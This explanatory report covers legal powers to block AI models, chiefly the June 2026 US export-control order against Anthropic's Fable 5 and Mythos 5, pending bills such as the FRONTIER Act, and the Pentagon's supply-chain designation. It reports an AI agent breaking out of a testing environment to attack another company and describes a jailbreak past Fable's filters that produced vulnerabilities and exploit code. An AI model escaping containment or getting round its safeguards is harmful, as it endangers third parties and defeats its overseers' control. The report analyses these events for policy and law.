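# Legal powers to block AI models, and whether they can be confined to their intended targets

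## What a power to block an AI model consists of

A blocking power is legal authority to forbid, suspend or restrict the development, release or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments have held such powers over medicines and aircraft for decades, but powers over AI models are recent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law against two models made by the company Anthropic, and by the end of that year members of Congress had several proposals for a power written specifically for AI. The European Union already has such a power. These laws and bills differ in almost every detail but share a drafting problem. Their drafters have certain dangerous models in mind and must describe them in words that officials will later apply to models nobody has built yet.

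### How developers train, release and change a model

The models at issue are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions. US bills call them foundation models. To train one, a developer starts with a huge collection of random numbers, called weights, and has a computer use them to predict, say, the next word of a passage. The computer compares its prediction with the real next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then trains the model further by showing it examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or rewarding it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. Several US bills set a threshold of 10^26 operations and call a model above it a frontier model, though the term also means, more loosely,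 any general-purpose model among the most capable. A model's abilities come from training rather than being programmed by hand, so the developer has to find them by testing, sometimes long after training has ended. The developer can count training compute in advance, which is one reason legislators use it.

Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so the main choice at release is whether to publish them. With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to the model there. The developer can log those requests, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. Anyone can copy the file, run it and pass it on, and an order to the developer will not bring the copies back. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment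 and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that one of the models involved was still unreleased, so a power that covered only release would not have applied to it.

To stop misuse, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that scan inputs and outputs, and reserve the strongest abilities for customers whose identity they have checked. A jailbreak is a way round these defences, such as splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, and someone who has the weights can often train it away. Filters and access checks run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. The same weights can therefore be fairly safe behind one company's filters and dangerous without them, and a law has to specify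 whether the model should be assessed alone or as users encounter it.

People can also derive new models from one that has been released. Someone with the weights can fine-tune them, merge them with those of another model, prune them (delete the ones that matter least) or quantize them (store them with fewer digits, so that the model runs on cheaper machines). Someone without the weights can still collect the model's answers and train a new model on those. It is not obvious whether an order against the original should also cover these derived models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, extends an emergency order to modified versions unless the order provides otherwise. The order also covers a new model trained on the original's outputs, but only if someone develops it after the government serves the order and the outputs make up a substantial part of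 its training.

### The parts of a blocking power

Any law that creates a power to block AI models has to specify which models and companies it covers, what danger someone must show, what an order can forbid, whom the order binds, who decides, how long the order lasts and who can review it. The FRONTIER Act specifies all of these, so it is a convenient example.

It covers foundation models above 10^26 operations. Other bills set financial thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill led by Ted Lieu, would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The danger the FRONTIER Act addresses is an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of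 damage from a short list of causes.

An order under the FRONTIER Act may suspend or restrict the development of a model, its deployment to others, or its use inside the company. The bill also allows orders that are limited to particular persons, purposes or channels of access, or that depend on whether specified safeguards are present. The government could, for instance, let a model stay online only while a certain filter is switched on. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. On a plain reading, it would not bind a hobbyist who downloaded the weights earlier and works alone.

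The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. Lieu's bill gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Who decides can change considerably between drafts of nearly the same bill. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, had circulated an earlier version that relied on private verifiers. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The bill as introduced instead lets the secretary act first, and the developer goes to court afterwards.

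A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. The secretary may renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department and can later challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Some blocking powers need no order. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Senate bill of that name, which would ban the deployment of any model above 10^26 operations whose developer has not taken part in a federal testing programme. If officials are slow, a law that bans release until the developer has met a condition may keep a model off the market, whereas a law that requires an order leaves it on the market.

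An invented clause shows how much hangs on single words:

> The Secretary may, for up to 90 days, forbid a company to release a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that can help a novice disable a power grid.

Suppose that four models all have this ability and are equally dangerous. A large company is about to sell remote access to one that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. A rival laboratory has one just as large but uses it only in-house. A small firm with efficient methods has reached the same ability with 4 × 10^25 operations. A graduate student plans to post a modified copy of a large model whose weights somebody else has published. The clause covers only the large company. Replacing "release" with "release or use" would add the rival laboratory, removing the compute figure would add the small firm, and replacing "company" with "person" would add the student. These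 edits also have side effects. For example, once the clause covers use, the secretary can stop the laboratory's own engineers from running the model to find out what is wrong with it.

### Overreach and underreach

A power overreaches when it covers models, users or uses that its drafters did not mean to cover, and underreaches when it misses some that they did. Applying either term requires knowing what was intended, and a bill's sponsors do not always intend the same thing. When six House members announced the FRONTIER Act, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, described its target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not start-ups. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to a kind of event, citing a model's escape from its developer's test environment that same week. Both statements appear in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte,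 Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). For now the two targets largely coincide, since the companies with the biggest models also run such tests. But if a small firm's model escaped, a bill that fitted Franklin's description would miss it, and so would underreach by Houchin's.

Reducing the number of dangerous models a statute misses often increases the number of harmless ones it blocks, and vice versa, because a statute can rarely test for danger directly. It has to use something that tends to go with danger, such as compute, revenue or a high score on a test. Suppose ten models are ranked by training compute, and the dangerous ones are the two largest and the sixth largest. A threshold just below the two largest covers no harmless models but misses the sixth. Any threshold low enough to include the sixth also covers the three harmless models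 ranked above it.

A better indicator than compute would mean both blocking fewer harmless models and missing fewer dangerous ones. Examining each model carefully would do the same, but it takes time, and until it is finished a dangerous model may stay available or a harmless one may stay blocked. Exceptions have a similar problem. An exemption for security research spares real researchers, but anyone who can pass for one can also use it.

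A narrowly worded order can also overreach if the developer has no way to comply with it narrowly. The June 2026 order restricted access to Anthropic's models only for foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, Roll Call reported, so it suspended access for everybody. To keep an order's effect narrow, legislators need to know what a developer can switch off separately, and how quickly.

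### What is in force and what is only proposed

At the end of 2026, no US federal statute gives the government a power written specifically to block AI models, but the executive branch can adapt older powers. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The department lifted the requirement on June 30 but still has the authority it relied on.

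California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-model laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer can meet these duties to plan and disclose and still release a dangerous model. California may go further. Mills reports that its governor told officials in September 2026 to explore a kill switch. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

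Everything else is a proposal. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of the four, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, Obernolte, Trahan and eight other members were still asking House leaders to move AI legislation, in a letter included in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

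The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day that the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The official record lists H.R. 9917 only as introduced.

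Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the newest House bill, the American AI Security Act, on September 18, 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers to let the National Security Agency evaluate powerful models before release. This requirement is weaker than a veto because, unless the bill attaches a consequence to a bad result, a developer could still release a model that failed the evaluation.

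The oldest of the Senate proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), has the same gap. It allows deployment on the condition that developers take part in the tests and hand over what the Energy Department requests. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. Legisletter lists no later action. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

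A second Senate effort has more powerful backers but has produced no public text. Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe and let companies challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion in September. The talks had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

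In June 2026, the month of the order against Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent auditors test frontier models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones before deployment. Penalties would scale with a company's revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. The plan is Anthropic's own draft, not a bill before Congress.

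None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

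## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the government had never before enforced such controls to limit access to an AI model. Officials applied rules about shipments and blueprints to a service that runs on a company's own servers, and the order went well beyond the legal provisions they cited.

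### From the jailbreak report to the return of access

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, including filters called classifiers that cut off answers to dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards were therefore the main barrier to the public using the same model for hacking.

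Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past them. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

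At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence, until further notice, for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer within hours.

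Commerce issued the order as an is-informed letter. It usually controls an item by publishing a rule that binds every exporter, whereas an is-informed letter is private and takes effect at once. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with particular buyers in China. The letters often precede a wider public restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, but not the use of a letter.

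After two weeks of intensive talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of institutions at more than 100. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted the listed institutions more than Fable 5's filters.

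Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding requests than the old one. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. He cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

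Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners. So officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos even after lifting the legal restriction.

### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter covered exports to any destination outside the United States and access by foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic could have complied with most of the first restriction by blocking foreign internet addresses, since it already blocks access from inside China. To comply with the second, it would have had to distinguish, for example, a German student in Boston from her American roommate. It had no reliable way to do this, and the order left no time to build one.

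Many people also reach a model through another company's product. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how secondary firms build services on the big developers' models. The developer may then know its business customer but nothing about the person using the service. A company facing criminal penalties had good reason not to guess its users' nationalities, though Reddie adds that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

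Some of the people best placed to use the models against hackers lost access. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering defensive work. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also lost it. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that they might include researchers the company needed to fix the problem. An order limited to users abroad would probably have spared most Americans, but not the allies.

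### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest version of the administration's case in a June 13 post. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that it was hard to call that anything other than serious. His account is second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government.

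According to Anthropic, the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, the company described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single piece of exploit code.

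Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and at least one outside expert broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported her view that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that she thought the jailbreak was easy to perform but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

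The government's better argument also rests on how easy the jailbreak was. Even if they accepted that this output was harmless, officials could worry that a cleverer prompt might reach something much worse, since a simple one had already got past the filters. Anthropic's answer relies on the safety margin in its classifiers, which it deliberately set to block many requests that are probably innocent and allow only those that looked very clearly safe. A jailbreak could therefore get some of the blocked requests through without coming near the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks reported so far were of this minor kind, and that nobody had found a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

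The public evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak produced. It is much harder to judge from outside whether Amodei refused a reasonable request. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers at the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

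Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a judge found the designation and other measures illegal in August. A source also told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If this suspicion was a reason for the order, it fits the legal grounds better than the jailbreak does.

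### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a statutory provision on emerging technology and a regulation on foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the Commerce Secretary to place controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The text, reproduced on FindLaw, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress foresaw letters like this one. But the section applies only to technology that the government has already "identified" through the process in subsection (a). That process requires several departments to consider together how far foreign countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect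 its development in the United States. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through this process and, if not, on what basis it claimed to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Kessler testified in July that the letter had undergone no interagency review and had needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. That may well be correct for letters that rest on the Bureau's own regulations, but section 4817 requires an interagency step. The letter could not properly rest on that section unless some earlier process had already identified a category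 of technology that included Fable and Mythos.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), has no such step. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the Bureau may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve, or end up with, military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and two groups of countries that include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The rule defines both military-intelligence end users and end uses narrowly. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. An end use must involve developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of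 such an organisation.

Lutnick's letter covered all foreign persons in every country. A hospital in Toronto therefore lost access under its terms, although the hospital is not a military-intelligence organisation and Canada is not on the list. If Anthropic had been able to block only the people the letter covered, an American in Virginia who was passing Fable's answers to the GRU would have kept access. A licence application from the hospital would have been unlikely to succeed, because the regulation requires officials to review applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for the GRU but not for a hospital.

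Commerce's best defence of this breadth is the word "diversion" in the regulation. People can share or resell an account with an AI service, and a front company in a friendly country can pass on what it learns. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a requirement on these grounds that covers every country and use. If the possibility of diversion were enough, the regulation's list of countries would also serve no purpose, because almost anything could reach China through a third country.

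Nationality also has little to do with the danger that officials described. An American criminal can use the same jailbreak as a Russian spy. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly as Lutnick wrote it, Americans could have kept using Fable with its safeguards unrepaired. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because it took the model away from everyone, or because it pressured Anthropic to write a fix.

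### Whether remote access is an export

Both provisions apply to exports, reexports (moving an item from one foreign country to another) and transfers. Unless using Fable over the internet counts as one of these, even a well-founded fear of Chinese intelligence would not have allowed Commerce to use either provision.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, an export in the ordinary sense is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian colleague at the next desk, the company has exported them to Brazil. The rule does not apply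 to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*.

A release occurs only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange that technology or code in speech or writing. A release probably does occur when an Anthropic employee works directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. An ordinary user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or code.

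For years Commerce had told companies that services of this kind were not exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a business that rented out computing capacity over the internet, and concluded that the service was not subject to the export rules because the provider sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do in 2026. The opinion kept a restriction on knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.

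A second opinion, from 2011, concerned the cloud companies' own foreign staff. Under it, a provider did not make a deemed export if a foreign network administrator looked at controlled data that a customer had uploaded, because the provider was not the exporter. Export Law Blog quotes the reasoning.

The closest precedent for an AI service is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who used complete applications on an American server without downloading them. The Bureau found no export of software, even when the user was a foreign government. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without saying when. That leaves some room to argue that a model's answers export technology even though the model stays where it is. Advisory opinions also depend on their facts, and in 2009 the question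 of a program that could write an attack on request had not come up.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes two more points against the government. When Commerce revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The regulation also excludes object code, the machine-readable version of a program, from the definition of a deemed export. A foreign employee in the United States may therefore receive a complete working program, as long as nobody shows them the source code. It would be odd to bar the same employee from sending questions to a program on somebody else's server.

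A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. It is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes write a bill to remove a doubt, and a vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. If enacted, the bill would largely settle whether Commerce can control remote access, but it would not make the military-intelligence rule apply to Canada.

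### The case for the government's reading

Rozenshtein's argument, the most promising one for Commerce, starts from the model's answers. Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is under export control. If a user in Minsk gets past Fable's filters and receives working instructions for building such a tool, necessary information has left the United States, and Commerce can say so without stretching the meaning of "release". Anthropic cannot know in advance which answers will contain such information, so if its filters are unreliable, the only sure way to stop the illegal exports is to stop all the answers.

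The last step depends on the disputed quality of the filters, since a blanket ban makes sense only if they are poor. There are also legal difficulties. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the models without identifying any answers, or any controlled items that the answers might help someone build. The answers do not exist until someone asks for them, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, so this is another case of potential access.

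Treating Fable's answers as the export also raises the question of a statutory exception. Section 4817 does not let Commerce control anything protected by 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which covers "informational materials". The more the government says that its real target is the text Fable writes, the more it appears to be restricting information. The exception limits only the emerging-technology ground, so the military-intelligence rule would need a separate challenge.

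The government can also point to distillation, the practice of training a new model on another model's answers. A laboratory that does this well gets much of the original's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way. If repeated access lets a rival build a partial copy, the government can argue that having access to the model is not so different from possessing it.

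The Harvard Law Review answers that people can also recover source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulation does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. That is a good answer for foreigners inside the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because object code sent out of the country can still count as an ordinary export of software. Even so, distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so concern about it would support limits on heavy or suspicious use much better than a ban that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking a single question.

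The government's reading looks plausible for employees who handle the weights and for answers that contain real attack code. But for the great majority of users, it departs from what the Bureau had told companies since 2009.

Commerce had alternatives, though each had problems. Under President Biden it had created a control-list entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, the one that protects informational materials. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control, under category 0Y521, that sets out the technical features of the models it is worried about. Other developers could then at least tell whether their own models were covered.

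### The lawsuit, and what companies learned

On June 23, one of Anthropic's customers sued the government over the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable was protected as informational material.

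The court never decided any of this, because access was restored a week after Legion filed and the company dropped the case. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government can avoid a ruling on such an order by withdrawing it before a judge decides, and a customer whose service has been restored has little reason to continue the case.

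There has been no ruling against Commerce, so it can still send another letter. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, since the scheme in President Trump's June executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, at the government's request and without a public order.

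## Why national-security wording tends to widen a power

The Commerce Department used a rule about foreign military intelligence to cut off a hospital in Toronto. Officials have stretched other security laws too, for reasons that have more to do with how legislators write such laws and how judges read them than with AI. Three recent disputes outside export control show when this works and when it fails. They concern the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", President Trump's emergency tariffs, and the 2024 law against TikTok.

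### How the widening works

The widening usually starts with an undefined term. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten to impair the national security. The act does not define national security, and it requires officials to consider the country's economic welfare as well as its defence. In 2018 Trump used the section against foreign steel, a material for warships, and in 2025 he used it against kitchen cabinets. Other statutes openly leave the judgement to the official who will act on it. The immigration provision behind Trump's travel ban applies whenever the president "finds" that someone's entry would be detrimental to American interests. In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Supreme Court said the provision "exudes deference" to the president in every clause.

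Laura Donohue's *The Limits of National Security* (2011) traces how the meaning of "national security" expanded from preserving the union in the first century of the United States to managing a wide range of risks after the Cold War. J. Benton Heath's *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* (2020) argues that security policy now covers dangers such as cyberattacks, disease and climate change. These dangers can arise without an enemy state and have no obvious end, so it is hard to say where security policy stops and ordinary economic regulation begins.

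The evidence for a threat is often secret. In cases about terrorist designations, for instance, the government may show classified material to the judges but withhold it from the designated organisation, which then cannot point out mistakes in it. A developer would be in much the same position if the criteria for testing its AI model were secret.

Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court observed that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive in security matters unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), it accepted that the government may have to act on informed judgement rather than hard proof. Judges have good reasons to defer, since they have no intelligence staff and a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. But Robert Chesney argued in *National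 Security Fact Deference* (2009) that courts should check whether the executive's supposed advantages in information and expertise exist in the case before them. Without that check, a court may defer to an official who did no analysis and is no more likely than the judge to be right.

Meanwhile the order is already in force, and even a company that wins may have to wait for relief. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found procedural faults in the Pentagon's designation of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". It sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the designation in place.

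If a use of the power is not overturned, officials can cite it to justify the next one. When the Supreme Court upheld a presidential settlement of claims against Iran in Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), it relied partly on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. The set of precedents also favors the government, because officials can still cite an order that they withdrew before any court ruled on it, such as the one against Fable.

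Even officials acting in good faith will read their powers broadly if they expect blame for failing to prevent an attack but little for blocking a harmless product. Judges who defer to them will often let that reading stand.

### The supply-chain designation

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)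 noted that the threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated the company as essential to it.

On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban. The formal letters that reached Anthropic on March 4 concerned only military procurement. They relied on two statutes that define "supply chain risk" similarly but send legal challenges to different courts. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) dealt with the newer statute.

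| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
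| To what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| First ruling | March 26: a district judge in California blocks the designation for the time being | April 8: the D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the designation is unlawful | September 25: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

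In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the older statute covers covert acts and hacks. Its definition requires an adversary, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms, and that otherwise the statute would place no limit on the secretary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it due process.

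The Pentagon's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have made the risk assessment. Michael dated his memorandum March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company. Yet Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Dario Amodei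 about the contract the day after the designation.

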